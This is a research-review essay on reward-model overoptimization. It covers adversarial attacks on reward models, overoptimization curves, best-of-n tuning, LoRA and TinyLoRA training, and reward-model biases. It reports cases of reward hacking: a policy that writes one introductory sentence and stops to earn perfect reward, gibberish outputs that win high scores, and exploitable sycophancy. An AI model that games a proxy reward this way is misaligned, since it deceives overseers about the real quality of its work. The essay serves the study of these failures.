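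For the smallest reward model, exploitation grew steadily with the number of tokens. One real token had little effect, although one unrestricted vector substantially raised the score on the batch used to optimize it. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 carries about 17 bits, far fewer than a vector with over a thousand free entries. But adding more tokens also changes the text more, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of control dimension and control size.

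The two larger reward models mostly resisted attack. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to its scoring rule. The rule gives each solution the score of its worst step, and added tokens cannot remove an existing bad step.

When Tiwari and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model against the same Qwen model's scores, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write one short sentence introducing a step-by-step solution and then stop, so its answers contained no steps that could be wrong. That sentence is much shorter than the 100 added tokens that had failed. The attack with added tokens could not use this exploit because it had to leave the flawed solution in place, so what the attack could change mattered more than how many free choices it had.

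Reward models can make extreme errors when attacks aren't restricted to ordinary language. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack that uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce text, which is then scrambled into nonsense before scoring. The attack targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2. The nonsense averaged scores of 33.6 and 43.8 under two scrambling methods, compared with 17.5 for reference answers written by GPT-5.

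Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in two older reward models and found nothing that would raise the average score much at a realistic KL divergence. The gibberish results do not contradict this, because an ordinary language model would almost never write such text. Reaching it would take a very large KL divergence, so a limit on control size should prevent this exploit. A small control might be unable to produce such text, but the attack included no comparison with smaller controls.

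### Where the comparison with steering fails

Godfrey and colleagues optimized a separate change for every image, so their attack, like best-of-n, could exploit an error that occurred on only one input. A steering vector or a LoRA has to serve all prompts at once, and Fort's rule gives a rough estimate of how many prompts it could control independently. A steering vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits holds 65,536 bits. At 16 to 25 bits of control per bit of output, it could make an independent best-of-1,024 choice for about 260 to 410 prompts. This is a large extrapolation, since Fort tested at most eight prompts at a time.

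Sharing a control across prompts therefore limits the exploitation of errors that differ from prompt to prompt. It offers little protection against an error shared by all prompts, because the optimizer does not need a separate choice for each prompt. The universal perturbations and the fixed responses that fool judges both exploit shared errors.

A steering control also affects the reward model only through the text or images the steered model generates. An attacker who changes pixels or appends an embedding vector can give the reward model inputs that no generator would produce, so results from such attacks may overstate what a small steering control can do. They could also understate it, as with the Qwen reward model, because a steered generator can replace the whole answer.

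The largest difference from steering is that attacks on classifiers hold the correct label fixed, so there is no gain in true reward at which to compare a small control with a large one. Steering usually changes quality along with the score. As with the hand-picked subspaces in the linear model, an attack experiment that records only the score cannot show whether a gain is real or comes from exploitation.

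## Overoptimization curves for best-of-n, reinforcement learning and low-rank adapters

Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold model, in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90 percent of these pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy.

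This design makes the true reward easy to measure, but the gold model has errors that the experiment cannot detect. If it overvalues long answers, an optimizer that writes longer answers will appear to improve. Other researchers have since reused the design with open models. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, pairs a gold model of 7 billion parameters with proxies of 70 million and 160 million. Wang and colleagues report the same rise and fall across alignment methods and model sizes.

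### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This $d$ is a distance and has nothing to do with the control dimension, which usually has the same symbol. One formula fitted best-of-n and another fitted reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

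$R$ is the average gold score, with the starting model set to zero. A larger $\alpha$ makes the score rise faster, and a larger $\beta$ makes it start falling sooner. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy.

Setting its slope to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. It returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, chosen only for illustration, the peak is at a distance of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach. By the same method, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, the peak is at a distance of about 10, or a KL divergence of about 106 nats.

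Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the gold score for n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

They connect the coefficients to the two mechanisms described earlier, with noise in the proxy lowering $\alpha$ and movement beyond the range of the proxy's training data raising $\beta$. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy grew.

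More training data for the proxy also raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially.

Overoptimization also depends on which outputs the proxy misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that reversed the true order of either the best or the worst outputs. When the errors were among the best outputs, performance looked acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapsed as the divergence grew. A proxy that ranked the best outputs correctly was enough to guide training.

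In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, with or without the penalty. At the same distance, the penalty raised only the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

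### The KL divergence of best-of-n

The formula given earlier for the KL divergence of best-of-n comes from a short calculation. Rank all the outputs that the starting model could produce by proxy score, and let $u$ be an output's percentile on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random output is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of $n$ falls below $u$ only if all $n$ outputs do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

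$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb E[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The second step holds because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$ outputs. For $n=1{,}000$, this gives $6.908-0.999$, or about 5.9 nats, which corresponds to a distance of 2.4. Taking sixty times as many samples increases the distance by only about a third, to 3.2.

The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that two draws never tie. If the same output can come up more than once, the formula gives only an upper bound. If a starting model has only a few possible outputs, the KL divergence can stop growing. For example, when the top-scoring output has a probability of 0.5 percent, the divergence cannot exceed $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats, for any $n$.

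### How tuning one integer can lower the true reward

The only number a developer tunes in best-of-n is $n$, yet the true reward can still fall. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs. The most common one is worthless. A good one, with a true reward of 0.9, appears 16 percent of the time. The proxy's worst mistake is to give its top score of 1.0 to an output with a true reward of only 0.1, which appears 0.5 percent of the time. It also overvalues a mediocre output that appears 3.5 percent of the time. Wahi's probabilities and rewards give these averages:

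| $n$ | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight samples, best-of-$n$ selects the rare bad output only about 4 percent of the time, and most of the gain is real. With 1,000 samples, it selects that output 99 percent of the time. The harm comes from searching over more outputs for each prompt until the proxy's mistake about a rare one determines the result, and the number of tuned parameters does not limit this search.

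Wahi also tests a control that resembles a steering strength: a single parameter, capped in size, that shifts the probabilities of all five outputs along a fixed scale. With the same proxy, the true reward is still 0.60 at the cap, because the cap prevents the control from putting all its probability on the rare bad output, as it eventually would otherwise. With a second proxy that overvalues the common worthless output, the same capped control lowers the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04, because its single direction happens to lead toward that output.

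Gao and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between tuning one integer, the $n$ in best-of-n, and tuning a model's weights. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning had similar gold scores at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but later reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. So adjusting a network's weights did not consistently lead to more exploitation than adjusting $n$. This is only weak evidence about steering vectors, though, because a steering vector, unlike best-of-n, cannot make a separate choice for each prompt.

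### Choosing n before the true reward falls

The single setting does have an advantage, since developers can measure the true reward at different values of $n$ and stop at the best one. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, developed a method for this called HedgeTune. It needs a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, which can come from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. If $r_t(u)$ is the true reward at proxy percentile $u$, the method looks for the $n$ that satisfies

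$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The left side is the rate at which the true reward changes with $n$. The factor $1+n\ln u$ is positive above the percentile $e^{-1/n}$ and negative below it. At $n=100$, this percentile is 0.990, so a small increase in $n$ moves probability from the lower 99 percent of outputs to the top 1 percent. This raises the true reward as long as the outputs that gain probability are truly better than those that lose it.

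According to Khalaf and colleagues, as $n$ increases, the average true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem rules out more than one turning point for any bounded true reward, but this is too broad. For a counterexample, suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 60th percentiles of proxy reward and between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward is 0.12 at $n=2$, 0.05 at $n=10$, 0.25 at $n=140$ and 0.01 at $n=1{,}000$. A method that stops at the first peak would choose $n=2$ and miss the much higher peak near $n=140$. If the true reward rises and then falls only once as the proxy percentile increases, the average can have only one peak, but developers would have to check that this condition holds.

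In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy disagree with the true reward only among the top-scoring ones. They used a softer version of best-of-n, which draws one of the $n$ outputs at random but favors high scores by an adjustable amount. Even when the disagreement affected only the top 5 percent of responses, tuning this amount gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when $n$ was about 50 or more.

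They also trained proxies with 44 million parameters on comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. They applied each proxy to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The tuned methods stopped near the peak when the true reward rose and then fell. The original model was the best choice when a proxy was harmful from the start. The method can therefore prevent overoptimization, but it relies on measurements of the true reward, and having only one parameter does not protect it.

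When the search covers outputs, adjusting a single parameter can raise the proxy reward almost as efficiently as a model with unlimited freedom. Khalaf and colleagues replaced the fixed $n$ with a random number of samples, drawn from a Poisson distribution with an adjustable average. When proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this method can match the average proxy reward of the best possible KL-penalized model at any penalty strength, with at most 0.007 nats more KL divergence.

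### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues also optimized language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxies. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. If the gap grew with the square root of the number of parameters, it would have been about 2.2 times as large for the larger model.

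They had expected the larger model to overoptimize sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and a larger pretrained model differs from a smaller one in more than its number of adjustable weights. For example, it has learned more during pretraining. Comparing sizes therefore does not show what would happen if developers froze most of the weights in a single model.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that network size had a much stronger effect in smaller networks trained on control tasks. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, COVID-19 response, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards by hand, each with a deliberate flaw, so all the errors were systematic. Within each environment, they varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

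| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too small a penalty for poor health | No | No |
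| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of treatment cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the network controlled cars entering a highway, and the proxy rewarded the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway move faster, so average speed rose, but average travel time also rose because the stopped cars never arrived.

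Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. Because of them, a developer can't assume that a control slightly larger than a safe one will also be safe. Stopping a car is so simple that small networks could probably have represented it. They may have avoided the exploit because training did not find it. If so, better training could remove the protection without adding any parameters.

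Larger networks did not always do harm, and in Riverraid they improved both the true reward and a proxy that penalized shooting. The proxy rewarded a plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skillfully, survived longer and generally earned more points.

### Finer actions with the same network

A separate traffic experiment by Pan and colleagues comes closer to testing finer control because it kept the network the same size. They rounded each acceleration the network chose to the nearest multiple of a step $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of possible accelerations, which adds one bit to each decision. As the actions became finer, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

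Coarser actions therefore gave more true reward for about the same proxy reward, as a protective restriction should. This is the closest early evidence that restricting control can reduce exploitation of a systematic error. However, the restriction reduced the precision of actions without changing the number of trainable parameters. It also applied to every action, whereas rounding a steering strength would only limit one setting that the model uses for all its outputs. Pan and colleagues tested it only in traffic, where coarse accelerations may make particular exploits difficult.

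Other kinds of capability had similar but weaker effects. In the COVID-19 environment, more testing gave the network better information about infections, but the true reward fell slightly and the proxy reward did not clearly change. In Riverraid, longer training with the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Longer training can thus produce overoptimization even where a larger network doesn't.

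Most of the proxies correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, including several that led the true reward to fall sharply, so checking a proxy on ordinary behavior would have given little warning. The experiments also did not compare the networks at equal gains in true reward or at equal distances from a common starting policy, so the effect of network size may include faster or better learning.

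### RLHF with low-rank adapters

Low-rank adapters allow a more direct comparison, because developers can start from the same language model and change only which weights are trainable. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, used rank-8 LoRA for RLHF on LLaMA 7B. The adapters had about 0.2 percent as many parameters as the full model. Several language models compared the trained model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

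The starting model won 37.0 percent of these comparisons. A publicly released version with all its weights trained won 46.7 percent. The LoRA version won 47.5 percent with the same kind of KL penalty and 48.2 percent without any penalty. Sun and colleagues suggest that freezing most of the weights keeps the model close to its starting point and makes the penalty less necessary.

Their measurements support only part of this explanation. Late in training, KL divergence was about six times as large without a penalty as with the standard one, so LoRA alone did not keep the model close to its starting point. Across their training settings, win rates rose quickly with KL divergence, peaked at 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer), and then dropped significantly. Training few parameters therefore did not prevent overoptimization. To test whether it reduced overoptimization,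 Sun and colleagues would also have had to train all the weights without a penalty, but they lacked the computing power.

They also asked the models for short biographies of 183 people and checked the individual facts.

| Model | Correct facts | Facts per biography | Tokens per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 19.3 | 121 |
| All weights, KL penalty | 34.5% | 37.1 | 248 |
| Rank 8, KL penalty | 39.4% | 26.7 | 171 |
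| Rank 8, Jensen–Shannon penalty | 38.2% | 30.7 | 199 |
| Rank 8, no penalty | 38.4% | 33.9 | 218 |

The Jensen–Shannon penalty is an alternative to the KL penalty that compares the trained and starting models with their average. All the trained models wrote longer biographies than the starting model, but the LoRA models were nearly as accurate as the starting model. The fully trained model made more factual errors than the LoRA models and had a similar win rate. Among the early RLHF studies, this is the most favorable result for training fewer parameters.

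Length accounts for some of the difference. The fully trained model made the most claims, and adding more details about a little-known person is likely to introduce more errors. But without a penalty, LoRA produced almost as many facts and was about four points more accurate. The training runs also differed. Sun and colleagues evaluated win rates for their LoRA models after 100 steps, while the released model had the equivalent of 40. They did not match the models on KL divergence or proxy reward, so the better factual accuracy could come from LoRA or from other differences in training.

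In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared training all the weights with using LoRA at several ranks. They used the same reward model for every run on a given task, and a larger language model judged the outputs. The table gives the judge's scores, in percent, for PaLM 2 S, the largest of their three text models.

| Trained parameters | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Reddit summaries | Message summaries | Phone control |
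|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| Rank 1 | 98.2 | 57.9 | 85.0 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| Rank 4 | 96.7 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 73.9 | 84.5 |
| Rank 8 | 97.7 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 73.4 | 85.4 |
| Rank 16 | 96.4 | 61.3 | 86.5 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| All weights | 96.6 | 63.0 | 87.0 | 73.2 | 81.6 |

Sidahmed and colleagues write in their main text that performance improved with rank, but in their table caption they write that rank made no significant difference. The pattern across ranks varied by task. Phone control improved steadily with rank, but training all the weights did worse than rank 4. Rank 1 had the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score. An uninformative answer can be harmless, so the high harmlessness score does not show that rank 1 exploited the reward model less.

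The smallest model, PaLM 2 XXS, did worse at phone control after training. Its score fell from 24.3 percent to 14.6 percent with rank-16 LoRA and to 11.7 percent when all weights were trained. Overoptimization could explain this, with slightly less harm when fewer parameters were trained, but so could unstable training. The proxy rewards would help tell these apart, because overoptimization requires the proxy reward to rise as quality falls. Sidahmed and colleagues published final judge scores without curves of proxy reward or KL divergence. They list reward hacking as a problem for future work and suggest averaging the weights of several models to reduce it.

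### Comparing ranks at unequal distances

No published study appears to plot both proxy and gold reward across several LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) checks a proxy against a second reward model during LoRA training, but only at rank 16. The other comparisons usually measure performance after a fixed amount of training, which can produce a difference between ranks even if rank has no effect on exploitation.

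For example, a LoRA adapter and full fine-tuning might both follow the illustrative reinforcement learning curve with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, but after the same number of steps, full fine-tuning has moved the model a distance of 20 and LoRA only 10. The gold score is then 2.0 for full fine-tuning and 3.1 for LoRA, so LoRA appears to prevent overoptimization. Halfway through training, full fine-tuning is at a distance of 10 with a score of 3.1, and LoRA is at 5 with a score of 2.6, so full fine-tuning appears better. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the two methods are at different points on the same curve.

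Using the same learning rate does not solve this problem. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how far each update moved the behavior of a robot-control model on 50 simulated tasks. Rank-64 LoRA needed a learning rate 11 times as high as full fine-tuning to produce the same KL divergence per update, and a rank-4 adapter needed one 65 times as high. Even at a constant learning rate, updates at the end of training would have produced 1.2 to 3.2 times as much KL divergence as updates at the beginning.

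At a common default learning rate, these differences can make rank seem more important than it is. Standard rank-64 LoRA took steps 2.75 times as large as intended and averaged 61 percent success late in training. A rank-4 adapter with controlled steps and a sixteenth as many parameters averaged 71 percent, the same as full fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues matched update sizes across four kinds of control, the differences in success largely disappeared.

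Step size explained only part of the improvement. A rank-4 adapter with controlled steps but a standard random starting point averaged 66 percent, about halfway between the other two results. The rest of the improvement came from starting the adapter along the main input directions of the frozen weights. These experiments rewarded success at the task itself, so they show how to make a fair comparison but do not measure exploitation of a flawed proxy.

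The same difficulty arises with language models trained on automatically checked answers. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) found that rank 256 changed the randomness of a model's outputs up to three times as much as rank 8. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a sudden collapse between ranks 64 and 128 under a single training protocol. In both cases, a higher rank may have done harm partly by moving the model farther.

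Matching total KL divergence improves the comparison, but more of one control's divergence may still come from changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward. A fair test would therefore tune the learning rate separately for each rank and compare proxy scores at equal gold scores, before the gold score peaks.

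## Training runs with very few parameters

Even rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million parameters in a model with eight billion, so comparing LoRA ranks doesn't test much smaller parameter counts. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised a language model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76 to 91 percent by training just 13 parameters.

### How TinyLoRA gets down to one parameter

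LoRA's parameter count grows with the width of the model. An earlier variant, LoRA-XS, avoids this by taking its directions from the frozen weights. It uses singular value decomposition, which rewrites any weight matrix $W$ as a list of paired input and output directions. Each pair has a strength, which is how much the matrix amplifies the part of an input that lies along the input direction. LoRA-XS keeps the $r$ strongest pairs fixed and trains only a small $r\times r$ matrix $R$ that remixes them:

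$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^\top$$

The matrices act on the input from right to left. $V^\top$ measures how much of the input lies along each of the $r$ input directions, $R$ mixes these measurements, $\Sigma$ multiplies the mixed values by the strengths, and $U$ converts the result back into a full-width output.

With $r=1$, LoRA-XS needs one parameter for each weight matrix. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers with seven such matrices each, so the minimum is still 560 parameters. TinyLoRA makes two further changes. It replaces $R$ with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices $P_i$ and trains only the $u$ coefficients $z_i$:

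$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{u} z_i P_i\right)V^\top$$

It also lets several weight matrices share the same coefficients. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the main experiment, has 196 of these matrices, seven in each of its 28 layers. Giving each matrix its own coefficient results in 196 parameters. Sharing each coefficient among about 15 matrices reduces this to 13, and sharing one coefficient among all of them reduces it to 1.

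Unlike LoRA, TinyLoRA fixes its directions before training, so it has the form $\theta_0+Pz$ from the first section. Training can make the coefficients arbitrarily large. Morris and colleagues kept two pairs of directions per matrix. Keeping more made the results worse, perhaps because a few coefficients are harder to optimize when each one changes more things.

### What 13 parameters can learn

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct final answers and using no KL penalty. For each number of parameters, they tried seven learning rates and kept the best, averaged over three random seeds, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the differences between parameter counts.

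Training one parameter raised accuracy from 76 to about 80 percent. Training 13 raised it to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent, about the same as with 10,000. Supervised training on worked solutions did much worse with so few parameters, reaching 83 percent with 13 and 84 percent with 120. It worked best with at least a million.

In a second experiment, they trained the same model on 8,523 harder problems with a small KL penalty and tested it on six math benchmarks. The table shows percent accuracy on three of them and the average across all six.

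| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 49 | 91.5 | 74.2 | 12.6 | 49.6 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 392 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 16.7 | 54.4 |
| 6,272 | 91.9 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 53.8 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Thirteen parameters achieved about two thirds of the average improvement from training all the weights, and 196 achieved 87 percent.

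The untrained model in the first row scored 88 percent on GSM8K, but it scored 76 percent in the first experiment, presumably because the prompting or scoring differed. Some of the headline rise from 76 to 91 percent may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems, so training only has to change its style. They suggest that a few parameters may be enough to make a model write longer solutions, which often improves accuracy in mathematics.

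Larger models needed fewer parameters. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training 16 parameters achieved only 29 percent of the full improvement, less than half the share that training 13 achieved in the larger model. If this trend continues, any protection from a fixed number of parameters would weaken as models grow. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen models may have needed fewer because they had seen similar problems during pretraining.

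### About one bit per episode

Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that reinforcement learning needs so few parameters because each episode provides little information. In an episode, the model attempts a problem once and receives a reward. A reward that only marks the answer right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. By contrast, a worked solution used for supervised training can carry information in every token.

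One of the company's training runs used about 10,000 math problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has nearly ten times that many parameters, and each parameter stores several bits. The rewards actually supplied less than the maximum, because a predictable outcome carries less than one bit. When a model solves 95 percent of its problems, each result carries 0.29 bits on average.

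The company's experiments were consistent with this argument. When the company tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning on two sets of math problems. On a larger and harder set, Qwen3-8B learned at almost the same pace at every rank. But in supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded what they could store.

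The argument explains why rank-1 LoRA has more than enough capacity, but not why 13 parameters are enough. Morris and colleagues' first experiment had 90,000 episodes, from three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each problem per pass. The rewards could therefore have supplied up to 90,000 bits, while 13 parameters of 16 bits store 208, about 0.2 percent as much. Most of the improvement fit into those 208 bits, so the rewards for different problems must have favored much the same change in the model.

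Morris and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes such a shared change easier to find. Over many attempts, features of an answer that affect the reward correlate with it, while irrelevant features average out. In supervised training, the model has no reward to show which tokens in a worked solution matter, so it has to imitate them all.

The source of the solutions may also explain part of the difference. Morris and colleagues' supervised models imitated solutions they had not written. Zhu and colleagues' TinyLoRA students learned from a teacher's feedback on their own outputs and kept most of the teacher's accuracy. A very small control can therefore learn without rewards if the target behavior is close to what the model already does.

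The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of how much such a control can store. Morris and colleagues tested updates smaller than one kilobyte on a three-billion-parameter model and got better results from 32-bit parameters than from 16-bit ones, even for the same total number of bits. Developers who cut the number of parameters can recover some of the lost performance by using higher precision for those that remain.

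A flawed reward should be about as easy to learn from as an accurate one. A reward model's score is continuous, so one episode can provide more than one bit of information. If the reward model favors long answers on every prompt, each episode pushes the steering parameters in the same direction, and 208 bits may be more than enough to store that preference.

### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

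A steering vector has thousands of parameters, but its effect is easier to interpret than a LoRA's because the same vector is added at every token. In 2025, Sinii and several colleagues matched full fine-tuning on math problems by training one vector per layer with reinforcement learning. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues studied what these vectors learn. They trained a vector in just one layer at a time and again rewarded only correct answers.

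In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and the fully trained one. No later layer processes the vector's effect, so it acts directly on the scores of possible next tokens. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first word of an answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

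The vector has 3,584 free parameters, but most of the improvement can be described in about 17 bits, enough to choose one token from a vocabulary of about 150,000. The model could already solve the extra problems, and a different opening word made it more likely to do so.

The other results were less simple. A vector one layer earlier in the same model improved accuracy more, and it also favored words about procedure, such as "calculations", and symbols that begin Python comments. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap, and its strongest effect was to favor "Step" as the opening word.

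Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, covered more tasks but trained their vectors by imitation. They trained a teacher with reinforcement learning, then trained one vector at each of several layers of the original model to reproduce the teacher's behavior. The vectors recovered over 85 percent of the teacher's improvement on most tasks, which included science questions, programming and following instructions. The vectors did much worse with teachers trained by other methods, whose behavior was further from the original model's.

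A fixed vector worked poorly near the output. Letting its strength vary from token to token improved the results, but a fixed correction with the same number of parameters did not. The results therefore depended on what the parameters could do, even when their number was the same.

Many different vectors produced similar improvements. On a science benchmark, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 67.5 percent accuracy with the first set of vectors. Cai and colleagues then trained seven more sets, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer. With the eighth set, the model still reached 62.0 percent. If exploits have as many alternative directions, blocking one would leave others that work almost as well.

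### Could such a small control exploit a flawed reward?

All of these training runs rewarded correct answers, so they don't show directly how training so few parameters affects a flawed reward. But reinforcement learning follows the same procedure whatever the reward measures. If training 13 parameters can raise a sound reward by 15 points, it can probably raise a flawed one too, provided the base model can already carry out the exploit and a small, consistent change makes it do so more often.

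Writing longer answers probably meets both conditions. Language models already write answers of many lengths, and Morris and colleagues name longer solutions as one way a few parameters could improve accuracy. In their runs on harder problems, models with larger controls tended to earn more reward and write longer answers. A very small control might therefore lengthen answers less but also improve them less. Singhal and colleagues ran the closest experiment with a flawed reward, but they trained far larger rank-16 adapters, and the resulting models did exploit length.

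Stock phrases may be just as easy to learn. With its trained last-layer vector, Qwen began answers with a particular word. The responses that fooled language-model judges in the earlier attack experiments were short and fixed, and Tiwari and colleagues' model got a perfect reward by writing one introductory sentence and stopping. A steering vector that made the right opening words and the end-of-answer token more likely might produce the same behavior.

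Other exploits are less likely to fit in 13 parameters. An exploit that needs a different trick for every prompt would exceed what they can store. If the base model never produces an exploit, reinforcement learning has no examples of it to reward, however many parameters it trains.

A tight limit on parameters could make exploitation worse. Suppose a real improvement takes 100 parameters and an exploit takes one. A control with five parameters could learn the whole exploit but only a small part of the improvement. It might have a larger gap between proxy and true reward than a bigger control with the same true gain. The limit would help if the exploit took more parameters than the improvement. Researchers could test this directly by training TinyLoRA and the full model against the same reward with a known loophole, then comparing the gaps at equal true gain.

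### How complicated known exploits are

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested how many biases they could remove from reward models with simple corrections. They studied five reward models, including one that led a major benchmark. For each bias, they collected answers with and without some feature, such as extra length, and averaged the difference in the reward model's final activations. This gave a direction $p$, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from each activation $h$ before the model computed its score:

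$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

The correction reduced the correlation between score and length on the benchmark RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older reward model. Several newer models instead penalized long correct answers, and the correction reduced this bias too. It also reduced a bias against answers that express uncertainty, and it clearly reduced biases toward answers in particular positions in three of the five models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point.

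The correction did not work for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favored the wrong suggestion 24 to 63 percent of the time. The correction could not reduce sycophancy without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Fein and colleagues also classify a preference for the writing styles of particular language models as too complex for a single direction.

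A bias that is hard to remove from a reward model can still be easy to exploit. Reward models' preference for agreement is hard to separate from their judgment of what is correct, so removing the preference damages the judgment. To exploit the preference, a language model only has to follow the simple rule of agreeing with the user. The answer then depends on what the user believes, but chat models can already read a user's opinion from the prompt and repeat it.

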